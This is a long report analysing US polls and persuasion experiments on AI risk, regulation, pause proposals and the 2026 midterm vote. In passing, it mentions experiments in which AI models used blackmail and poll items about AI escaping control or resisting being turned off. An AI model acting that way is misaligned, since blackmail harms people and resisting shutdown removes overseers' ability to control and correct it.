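Other polls show that opinion of AI has grown more negative over the past year. In a Quinnipiac University poll from March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,531 adults in June, according to *Over half of Americans fear AI job loss as public anxiety rises*. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 73% of those surveyed were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in an earlier poll.

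### Could AI end humanity?

Many more people accept that AI could end humanity than expect it to. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a poll for the magazine The Argument that asked how likely this is. Two other polls asked whether it is possible. Common Dreams reports one of them, an October 2026 poll of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strong AI rules. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) covers the other, and Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023) gives its results more fully.

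| Poll | Date and sample | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters and Ipsos, in Tech Newsday | 9–15 May 2023, 4,415 adults | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% agreed, 22% disagreed, 17% were undecided |
| Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, in Common Dreams | October 2026, more than 3,000 likely voters | AI "could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity" | 65% agreed in Iowa, 61% in Michigan, 60% in Ohio |
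| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October 2026, 2,545 adults | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

These results are compatible because a voter who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty can agree that AI could eventually threaten humanity and still deny that extinction is likely. About six in ten Americans seem to accept the possibility, and about three in ten think extinction is likely or the risk is high. Campaigners would be misusing the six-in-ten figure if they cited it to claim that most voters expect AI to kill everyone.

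Extinction also came last among the dangers in the ABC poll. Far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%). Even people who think extinction is likely rarely treat AI as a political priority. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI.

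Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe has apparently changed little since 2023, when 61% of respondents in a national poll thought it could threaten civilisation. The comparison is loose because the Guardrails Action poll covered only likely voters in three states. The polls also asked about different outcomes, since civilisation could collapse without everyone dying.

### Support for regulation

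Most adults polled want more AI regulation. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, and 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 65% in February and March. Another 22% thought the amount was about right, and 8% said the government had done too much. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April how much regulation there should be, 48% wanted much more and 27% somewhat more.

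The majority is smaller when people choose between two approaches. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% thought AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, more than twice the 25% who preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Strict regulation goes further than YouGov's "somewhat more", and the Rutgers question also gave people a reason to prefer minimal regulation.

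People also support some specific rules. The Program for Public Consultation (2026) asked about AI programs that help decide insurance claims, loans, hiring and similar matters. Nationally, 78% favoured making new programs "first pass a government-designed test", and 22% opposed it. Support was 80% in Iowa and 76% in Ohio. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) states that none of the organisations behind the surveys advocates for policy positions. The question was about bias, privacy and compliance, so the results are only indirect evidence that people would want the same tests for a model that might escape human control.

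The change in opinion since ChatGPT's release is clearest among local politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and another 500 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

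### Pausing AI or banning superintelligence

Most of the polling on a pause or ban comes from organisations that want one. In the best-known poll, which accompanied the *Statement on Superintelligence*, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). If the same people answered both questions, more than a third of them must have supported both policies. Many were probably expressing a general wish for caution without having chosen between the two, though some may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. A majority also expected superhuman AI to arrive regardless of what they wanted.

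Two years earlier, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours safety rules, commissioned YouGov to poll 1,118 Americans. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence.

Two polls from September 2026 show how much results depend on the choices offered. Data for Progress described the bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to more than 1,300 likely voters. The bill would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. About a week later, CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most wanted to slow AI down and "very few" thought it should be stopped completely.

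A casual reader could conclude from the Data for Progress poll that the country wants to halt AI development, and from the CBS poll that almost nobody does. A pause until the government has written rules would end at some point, whereas "stopped completely" sounds permanent. People in the CBS poll could also choose to slow AI down. In the Data for Progress poll, voters who preferred that could only accept or reject the bill, and might well accept it as the only restriction on offer. In Congress, opponents would probably propose slower development as an amendment, so the CBS result may be a better guide to how support for the bill would hold up.

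### How wording moves the answer

Some people agree with whatever statement they hear, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate by the psychologist Jon Krosnick that the effect in human surveys is around 10%. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4% agreed that using AI in science would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", and 65.9% agreed that it would let humanity push beyond its current limits. Someone could believe both, but a group on either side could truthfully report a majority by publishing only the result it liked.

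A 2023 survey can be used to estimate how much question wording affects answers about AI policy. In it, 1,099 Americans rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 4.90 for "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and 3.40 for the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support".

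If people had answered consistently, the two averages would add up to 8, because an answer of 5 to one question corresponds to 3 on the other. They add up to 8.30. Suppose that the tendency to agree raises each answer by the same amount, *a*, and that true support is *s*:

s + a = 4.90

(8 − s) + a = 3.40

Solving the two equations gives *s* = 4.75 and *a* = 0.15. Neutral is 4, so true support is 0.75 above neutral. The "support" question gives 0.90, which is a fifth too high. Some respondents may have missed the word "oppose", which would have a similar effect. Either way, the public still leans towards regulation after the correction.

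A poll question that introduces only one side of an issue can have a larger effect on answers. On 6–11 September 2025, the progressive group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. A 2025 Gallup poll presented both sides. Respondents could call AI just the latest in a long line of technologies that people will learn to use, or "very different" from earlier ones and a threat to humans and society. They split 49% to 49%, according to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025). Wording does not explain the whole difference between the two polls, because dangerous use is a narrower idea than a threat to society.

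Some questions also combine two subjects. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters thought the 2028 presidential candidates should have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. A voter who cares only about her job has to say yes to AI regulation as well.

Leaving out a "not sure" option pushes people to give opinions they may not hold. In the Program for Public Consultation's question about government-designed tests, the share who gave no answer rounded to zero, although few Americans can have thought about such tests before. But leaving the option out does not always help the campaigners. In October 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing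 too fast, poll finds* (2026). Gottfried and colleagues report that when Pew offered "not sure" in February, 16% chose it, while 63% said too quickly, 19% the right pace and 2% too slowly. The worried share was almost the same in both polls, so unless opinion changed between February and October, people who would have chosen "not sure" seem mostly to have given one of the other two answers when they did not have that option.

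Polls differ on how many people think AI is developing too quickly. In an April 2026 poll for POLITICO, only 44% said it was (Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reproduces the article). Campaigners would have little reason to quote this figure instead of higher ones.

Hardly any of these questions mention what a policy would cost. About three-quarters of respondents in the Guardrails Action poll favoured a guaranteed jobs programme for people laid off because of AI, which would be expensive. The local officials in Hatz and colleagues' survey were more wary of an obvious expense. While 72% supported rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, 58% opposed a universal basic income as a response to AI and 24% supported it. Safety rules also delay products and perhaps raise prices, but these effects are harder to see.

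### Does it matter who pays for the poll?

Campaigners and independent pollsters have found similar results when they have asked similar questions. The three-state poll by Guardrails Action found that 60% to 65% agreed that AI could threaten human survival, close to the 61% in the Reuters poll who thought it could threaten civilisation. The Associated Press and NORC found that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, close to the Future of Life Institute's 83% on the same theme.

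Polls from the industry's side are harder to compare, because AI companies have little reason to publish figures on fear of extinction. A fairly close substitute is a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded to help the United States compete in technology. The think tank has good reason to emphasise competition, and Americans in the survey did favour US progress in AI, but majorities also supported government regulation and independent testing by experts.

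Sponsors therefore seem to influence the headlines mainly by choosing the question. Guardrails Action wants candidates to refuse the AI industry's money, and its poll found that roughly three-quarters of voters would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI super PACs. Few people would say that such money made them like a candidate more. The polls can't be fully compared on support for a ban, because the three clearest majorities come from the AI Policy Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Data for Progress, and CBS did not ask an equivalent question. The closest academic evidence is Bullock and colleagues' survey, where support for banning AI smarter than humans averaged 4.66 out of 7, somewhat above neutral.

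### Party, age, AI use and country

Democrats and Republicans disagree most about how well the government is doing. In Annenberg's summer poll, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said it had done too little to regulate AI. On the government-designed test, the gap was only four points, 82% to 78%. Some Democrats may be expressing their opinion of President Trump, who runs the government. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar pattern. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%.

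Republicans also seem to have gone from being more worried than Democrats about the most extreme risk to being less worried. In May 2023, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters were concerned that AI could harm humanity, according to Tech Newsday. In October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans told ABC's pollsters that the risk of extinction was high. The questions differ too much to compare the percentages directly, but different wording would not easily explain the reversal.

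Young adults have become the age group most critical of AI on several measures. In 2026, Gallup found that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. But in a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), those aged 18 to 34 were optimistic about AI's future development by 47% to 36%, while those over 65 were slightly pessimistic. Young people may dislike AI's effect on the job market and still be excited about the technology's future.

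People who use AI are only slightly less keen on regulation than people who don't. In Annenberg's summer poll, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of non-users. Rutgers found that half of Americans and 48% of daily users were worried about AI. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, but concern in Pew's polls barely changed.

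Americans were also more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked the same question (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). A campaign elsewhere would be unwise to assume that its public is as receptive.

### When people hear the other side

Opponents of strict rules have serious arguments, which AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) summarises fairly: premature regulation would sacrifice the benefits of AI and give up strategic ground to China. Pollsters have tested parts of this case on respondents, usually in a single sentence.

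Polls show mixed support for the argument that America must beat China in AI. In its 2023 poll, the AI Policy Institute worded the claim that America should build superintelligence before China does in five different ways, and Vox reports that most respondents rejected every version. In September 2026, CBS found that most Americans thought the country had to develop AI faster than China but still wanted development to slow down. The Associated Press and NORC found that slightly fewer than half rated competition with China as highly important, while eight in ten said the same of human control. People seem to accept competition as a goal but rank it below safety, at least when no one has told them the downsides of slowing down.

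National averages can also stay the same while individuals change their minds. Pew's figure for concern has been steady for three years, but it would be just as steady if a million people had become worried while another million had stopped worrying. To measure how firm opinions are, researchers would need to give people both cases in full and interview the same people again later. Randomised experiments on messages come closer to this than polls do.

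Trump's opposition had not turned most Republicans against AI regulation by October, the month before the election. Trump, whom many Republicans trust, has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI in the October ABC poll. Yet 54% of all Republicans in that poll said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate the technology. In Annenberg's polls, the share of Republicans saying "too little" was 53% in the winter and 58% in the summer, a difference that could be due to chance.

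## Experiments on whether hearing about AI risk changes minds

Concern about AI in Pew's polls has barely changed since August 2023, although campaigners have spent millions of dollars on warnings since then. The warnings may have persuaded nobody, or concern might have fallen without them. Polls alone can't show which is true, because they don't measure what the same public would have thought if it hadn't heard the warnings.

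The causal effect of a message is the difference between what people think after receiving it and what the same people would have thought without it. Researchers can't observe both in the same person, so they randomly assign some people to receive the message (the treatment group) and others not to (the control group). If the groups are large enough, they should be alike on average in every other way, so a difference in their answers afterwards probably comes from the message.

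### The persuasion rate

A message can't convince people who already agree with it or people who never receive it. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan allowed for both in 2007, when they estimated how many viewers the television channel Fox News had won over to the Republicans. Their measure, the persuasion rate, is the share of people not already convinced whom a message convinces:

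persuasion rate = (treated share − control share) ÷ difference in exposure ÷ share not convinced beforehand

The treated and control shares are the percentages of the treatment and control groups that hold the view afterwards. The difference in exposure is the share of the treatment group that received the message minus the share of the control group that received it anyway.

Suppose 55% of voters support mandatory testing of AI models. Everyone in the treatment group watches an advertisement for testing, and nobody in the control group does. Afterwards, support is 58% in the treatment group and still 55% in the control group. The persuasion rate is 0.03 ÷ 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 6.7%. If only half of the treatment group had watched, the rate would be 13.3%, because half as many viewers would have produced the same three-point difference.

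A campaign manager needs both numbers. The persuasion rate measures how convincing the advertisement is to people who see it, while the three points are what the campaign gained. A very convincing advertisement can gain almost nothing if few people watch it.

### An hour at Harvard

The most direct evidence on whether the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* changes minds comes from an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models will understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

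About 180 people attended the event, and Kestin and Soares matched the anonymous surveys that 89 of them completed before and after it. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the likelihood that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. After the event, 29 chose a higher range, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

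Estimates rose most among people who were new to the subject. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one, and their average rose by 12 percentage points. The average rose by 10 points among people with moderate knowledge and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Of the 10 self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. All these groups began with similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger rise was not simply due to a lower starting point.

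But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Someone who found the talk eye-opening may have concluded she had known very little beforehand, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they were. The result for experts comes from two people.

This audience was also very different from the electorate. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was already about 50%. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though they were not told to assume that development would go unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% of the matched group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll. Afterwards the figure was 96%, a net gain of two people. Only six people had not agreed at first, so using the first survey as a control group would give a persuasion rate of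 33%. That rate would mean little, because it would depend on two members of an audience that had chosen to hear Soares.

The lack of a control group matters less here than it would in a study lasting months, because little else is likely to change people's minds about extinction in an hour. But answering the same question twice can make people reconsider. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if those who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second, the remaining answers would exaggerate the talk's effect.

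Demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the researcher wants, are a more serious problem. One of the researchers had just spent an hour making his case to the audience. Anonymous polling would have reduced the pressure but not removed it. Nobody surveyed the audience again a week later, so the change may not have lasted beyond that evening.

Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. This probably did not affect the counts of who moved up or down, which are simple to make, but it may have affected which questions the survey asked and whether a disappointing result would have been published. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of the study's other weaknesses. Their results are decent evidence that people who are curious about the argument find it more convincing after hearing it in full, but very weak evidence about anyone else.

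Older before-and-after surveys have similar problems. *Paper summary* describes research on how Americans and Dutch people responded to media coverage of extinction risk. The research was by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of that risk. A reader warned against generalising from participants recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, because 74% of them had preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump. In a follow-up, *AI X-risk in the news*, concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after people saw an item from the *Economist*. The researchers suggested that trusted outlets might be more persuasive, but items from different outlets also differ in what they argue and how well they argue it.

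In Wilson's pilot study, 80% of people said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation. Asking people to judge how much they have changed is a weaker method than asking for their opinion before and after they read the article, because someone who supported regulation all along can easily say "more supportive" to express agreement with it.

### Reading about catastrophe

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, randomly assigned reading material to participants, mainly to test whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. From January to May 2026, they recruited Americans with no background in computer science through Prolific. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The researchers dropped anyone who failed a reading test, which left 815 people.

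Four of the five groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon. For each technology, one version described it in human terms and the other did not. The fifth group, 97 people, read warnings: extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton's fears, and Anthropic's account of experiments in which AI models used blackmail.

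Hou and colleagues compared the fifth group's answers before and after reading. On five-point scales, these readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points less favourably after reading, and their faith in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. Both changes were unlikely to be due to chance. Oddly, their fear of losing control of AI also fell, by 0.14 points, but that could have been due to chance.

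The fall probably reflects a change in the questions. Before reading, people rated fairly mild statements, such as the claim that AI systems can influence opinions. Afterwards they rated stronger ones, such as the claim that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Fewer people will agree with the stronger statements, regardless of what they have just read.

The neutral groups answered the same questions, so they can serve as a control group. Subtracting their average change, weighted by group size, gives a better estimate of the warnings' effect.

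| Opinion | Change after warnings | Change after neutral texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

By this comparison, the warnings raised fear of losing control, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It was about 0.2 points compared with people who read about language models and 0.6 compared with those who read about recommendation systems. One of the language-model texts stressed that nobody fully understands how these models work, and a later question covered almost the same point, so those readers may have become more worried too.

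Hou and colleagues treat a half-point change, one-eighth of the scale's range, as small but meaningful.

The warnings did not clearly change answers to the other questions. On average, readers were no more likely to expect or want AI to replace human workers and human companionship. The share who expected AI to put human experts out of work rose by nine percentage points, but with 13 outcomes measured, one such result could easily be due to chance. Readers also did not hold developers more responsible for harm. If anything, they placed slightly more of the blame on the AI system, which does not help campaigners, who want voters to demand rules for the companies.

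Describing AI in human terms made almost no difference. One version told readers that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The two versions produced identical changes in views of AI's effect on society when the text was about language models, and changes 0.05 points apart when it was about recommendation systems. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Campaigners probably gain little by writing that an AI "wants" to escape instead of describing the same behaviour technically, at least when people read the text only once.

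Random assignment does not remove demand effects, because people who have just read three warnings can guess what the researcher expects. These effects may be small in online surveys, where respondents have less reason to be polite than people sitting in front of a speaker. Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson tested for them in 2019 by telling some respondents what the researchers hoped to find. The results hardly changed, even when respondents could earn money by answering as the researchers hoped.

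The bigger difficulty is that few voters would read this much about AI risk. Participants received $16.50 and spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task. They were also more Democratic than the country, with 43% identifying as or leaning Democratic and 26% Republican. They gave their opinions immediately after reading, and the survey had no questions about regulation or voting.

### Shorter messages

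Hou and colleagues included the warnings partly because of an earlier experiment, which Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen reported in *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2025). In May 2024, the three researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a one-sentence definition of AI. Some also read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the dangers of AI. Everyone then gave opinions on scales from 1 to 7.

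Reading about the dangers lowered support for further development of AI by 0.67 points compared with reading only the definition. It also led people to rate federal regulation 0.21 points more important. Reading about the benefits raised support for development by 0.24 points but did not reduce the perceived need for regulation.

The warning therefore changed opinions of the technology about three times as much as opinions of the policy. One reason may be that most people already wanted regulation. Another may be that some people who come to dislike AI still don't trust the government to regulate it. A campaign that measures its success by how many people become worried about AI could overestimate how many now want a law.

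The article covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, so the experiment is better evidence about warnings of everyday harm than about warnings of extinction. The comparison is also slightly unfair because Palm and her colleagues removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which they could not do in the group that had no article. The people who remained in the article groups may have been more attentive or more interested in AI than the people in the other group.

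*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment from 2021, tested a message closer to the extinction warnings. One group read a single sentence stating that some people think AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Afterwards, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no message and 59% of those who read a sentence about social progress. Pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference.

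These figures give a rough persuasion rate of about 5% (0.03 ÷ 1 ÷ 0.58), where persuading someone means turning a supporter of AI development into a non-supporter, and 58% of the control group were supporters. A 5% rate would be respectable for a one-sentence message, but the estimate is uncertain because the three-point difference could partly be chance and the published summary compares only the two messages with each other.

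Positive messages about AI can also persuade people. In Abel Brodeur's experiment on AI and the environment, which involved 2,142 Americans, such messages lowered support for regulation. Voters in a real campaign may hear both positive and negative messages, which can largely cancel each other out. Few experiments on AI have presented both sides to the same person, so most published effects come from people who heard only one.

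These results don't contradict the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which existential risk came last. That test ranked messages against one another and did not measure whether any of them changed opinions. The dial tests by Engagious also had no control group, so they measured people's reactions as they listened to a script, not whether it changed their opinions.

### What happens in real campaigns

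Political scientists have studied persuasion for much longer than anyone has studied messages about AI, and they usually find small effects. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements, most of them about the 2016 presidential candidates, in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. On average, watching one advertisement changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and the share intending to vote for the candidate by 0.7 percentage points.

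The half-point changes among Hou and colleagues' readers were ten times as large as the change in ratings that Coppock and his colleagues found. AI risk is not necessarily ten times as persuasive a subject, because Hou and colleagues' readers studied several pages, while Coppock and his colleagues showed people a short video about politicians they had known for years. Campaigns such as Protect What's Human mostly buy 30-second advertisements, whose effects are probably closer to those of the short video than to those of a half-hour reading task.

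In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which real campaigns had contacted randomly chosen voters, for instance by mail, by phone or at their doors. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Contact made months before the election sometimes had a persuasive effect when researchers measured it immediately, but that effect had faded by election day.

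Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw measured how quickly the effects of political advertising fade. During Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign for governor of Texas, they persuaded his staff to randomize when television ads began in different parts of the state, and they polled voters every day. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reports that a heavy week of advertising raised Perry's support by about five percentage points, but most of that gain had disappeared a week or so later.

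If messages about AI fade as quickly, a campaign's timing matters a great deal. Protect What's Human began almost nine months before the election. Its launch advertisements could have influenced a spring vote in a state legislature, but few viewers would still have felt their effect in November.

The effects of conversations may last longer. In a 2016 experiment, Broockman and Kalla found that a ten-minute talk on the doorstep, in which canvassers asked people to recall being judged for being different, reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. This is somewhat encouraging for volunteer groups, which can hold such conversations but can't afford much advertising. However, the canvassers drew on an experience almost everyone has had, and nobody has experienced superintelligence.

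Persuasion in real campaigns is also expensive because the campaign has to reach people before it can convince them. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports an estimate that traditional methods cost about $100 per persuaded voter, compared with $48 to $75 for chatbot conversations, though traditional methods can currently reach more people. At $100 each, the full $8 million budget of Protect What's Human would persuade 80,000 people, or about 16,000 in each of its five launch states, assuming that voters are as open to its message as the voters in that research were to theirs. Some of them would have changed their minds again by election day.

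### Is AI different because it is new?

There are good reasons to expect larger effects on a new issue. Most voters have heard so many arguments about taxes or immigration that one more makes little difference, and they already know where their party stands. Someone who has heard only a few arguments about AI may give more weight to the next one, and until recently the parties had not told voters what to think about it.

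Many people still seem to be new to the idea that AI could cause human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey of about 300 people recruited through Prolific. The researchers did not mention AI when they asked respondents to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and only about a quarter named AI. The others may well have heard the argument before but not thought of it when asked.

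Experiments on other unfamiliar policies have found much larger effects than experiments on presidential candidates. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment with messages about geoengineering, importing medicines, paying college athletes and the legal liability of social media companies. The researchers chose these subjects because few people discuss them and the parties are not strongly divided over them. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*, the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Part of the difference between this and the 0.7 points for presidential advertisements comes from what the researchers measured, because a respondent gives up nothing by changing her opinion about geoengineering but may have to abandon her party to change her vote.

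Kalla and Broockman's review is better evidence that party labels matter, because it compares campaigns that tried to win votes. Campaign contact did have some effect in primaries and in referendums on particular laws, where voters don't choose between parties. By this reasoning, messages about AI would have been more likely to change votes in the Manhattan primary that Alex Bores lost than in the November elections.

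The advantage may not last if Democrats and Republicans come to hold opposing positions on AI. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus showed how this can happen in a 2013 study of opinions on oil drilling and immigration. Participants normally found strong arguments more convincing than weak ones. But when told that the parties were far apart on the issue, they followed their own party even when its argument was weaker, and became more confident in their opinions.

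More recent work suggests that warnings could still have some effect. In 2023, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand published an experiment in which 4,531 Americans read arguments about 24 policy issues. Some also learned that their party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite position. The leader's position changed opinions, often by more than the argument did. But the argument worked about as well on people who knew their leader disagreed as on people who didn't.

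The two studies are less contradictory than they first appear. Suppose a warning about AI raises Republican support for regulation by four points, and hearing that Trump opposes regulation lowers it by six. Support falls by two points overall. A poll would suggest that the warning had failed, even though support would have been four points lower without it. On Tappin and his colleagues' evidence, campaigners should keep making their case to Republicans. But they would gain more by preventing a party split, for instance by recruiting Republican politicians to speak for them.

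Researchers already see signs that such a split could happen. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study that used thousands of survey responses to sort the public into four groups with different beliefs about AI, some of which strongly support it. The split was far from complete in October, when more than half of Republicans still wanted the government to do more about AI despite Trump's opposition.

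### From opinion to action

The AI experiments all measure beliefs, mostly a few minutes after reading. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a warning about AI makes people give the issue more weight when they choose a candidate. A few researchers have tested whether stories about extinction distract people from present harms, but this is also a question about attitudes.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people would notice these messages outside an experiment, either. In every experiment, the researchers made sure that people received the message, usually by paying them to read it, whereas a campaign has to compete with everything else on a viewer's screen.

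The link between opinion and action is just as uncertain. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people most likely to contact a representative, but did not count how many people did. The experiments in New Hampshire and Michigan showed that constituents can influence legislators on smoking and bullying, but there is no equivalent experiment on AI.

An experiment on votes would be expensive because the likely effects are small. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual standard of statistical significance, on a question where opinion is about evenly divided. The number of people she needs in each group is roughly

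n = 3.92 ÷ d²

where *d* is the size of the effect as a proportion. For an effect of three percentage points, *d* is 0.03 and she needs about 4,400 people in each group. For an effect of 0.7 points, like the one Coppock and his colleagues found, she needs 80,000. The 97 people who read Hou and colleagues' warnings were enough to detect a large change in opinion, but far too few to detect a realistic change in votes.

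Campaigners could run some useful tests much more cheaply. ControlAI could show its videos to a random half of a group of survey volunteers, send everyone the same link for writing to Congress a week later, and count how many people in each half used it. With a larger budget, the Future of Life Institute could randomly choose which cities see its advertisements first, as Perry's campaign did. It would then need to poll people in all of those cities about which issues will decide their vote, without mentioning the advertisements.

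## Did concern about AI decide votes in the 2026 midterms?

The midterm election of 3 November 2026 provides evidence about real votes, which the experiments on messages lack. However, nobody randomly assigned who heard about AI beforehand, and two polls of people who voted seem to contradict each other. In the Voter Poll, which the research firm SSRS ran and NBC News published as its exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent", according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the firm (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

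### Rating every issue or choosing one

Both results can be accurate because the pollsters asked different questions. SSRS had voters rate each issue separately, so they could call several issues crucial, while Cygnal made them choose one. A voter who cared most about grocery prices but also worried about a data centre near her home could be among the 56% in the SSRS poll who rated AI and data centres crucial or major, but not among Cygnal's 1%.

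Voters rated several other issues much higher than AI. The Iran war and immigration enforcement ranked above it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*. In the Voter Poll, 90% called corruption crucial or a major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. At least 79% of voters must therefore have rated both corruption and the cost of living as important, and at least 35% must have rated those two and AI as important. So when a pollster let voters choose only one issue, at least five in eight of those who called AI important had two other important issues to choose from.

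Other polls show the same pattern, including three from October that appear in Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, the libertarian magazine Reason, and an analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

| Poll | What voters did | Result for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll, in Nazzaro and Frazin | Rated each issue's importance to their vote | 23% crucial, 33% major factor |
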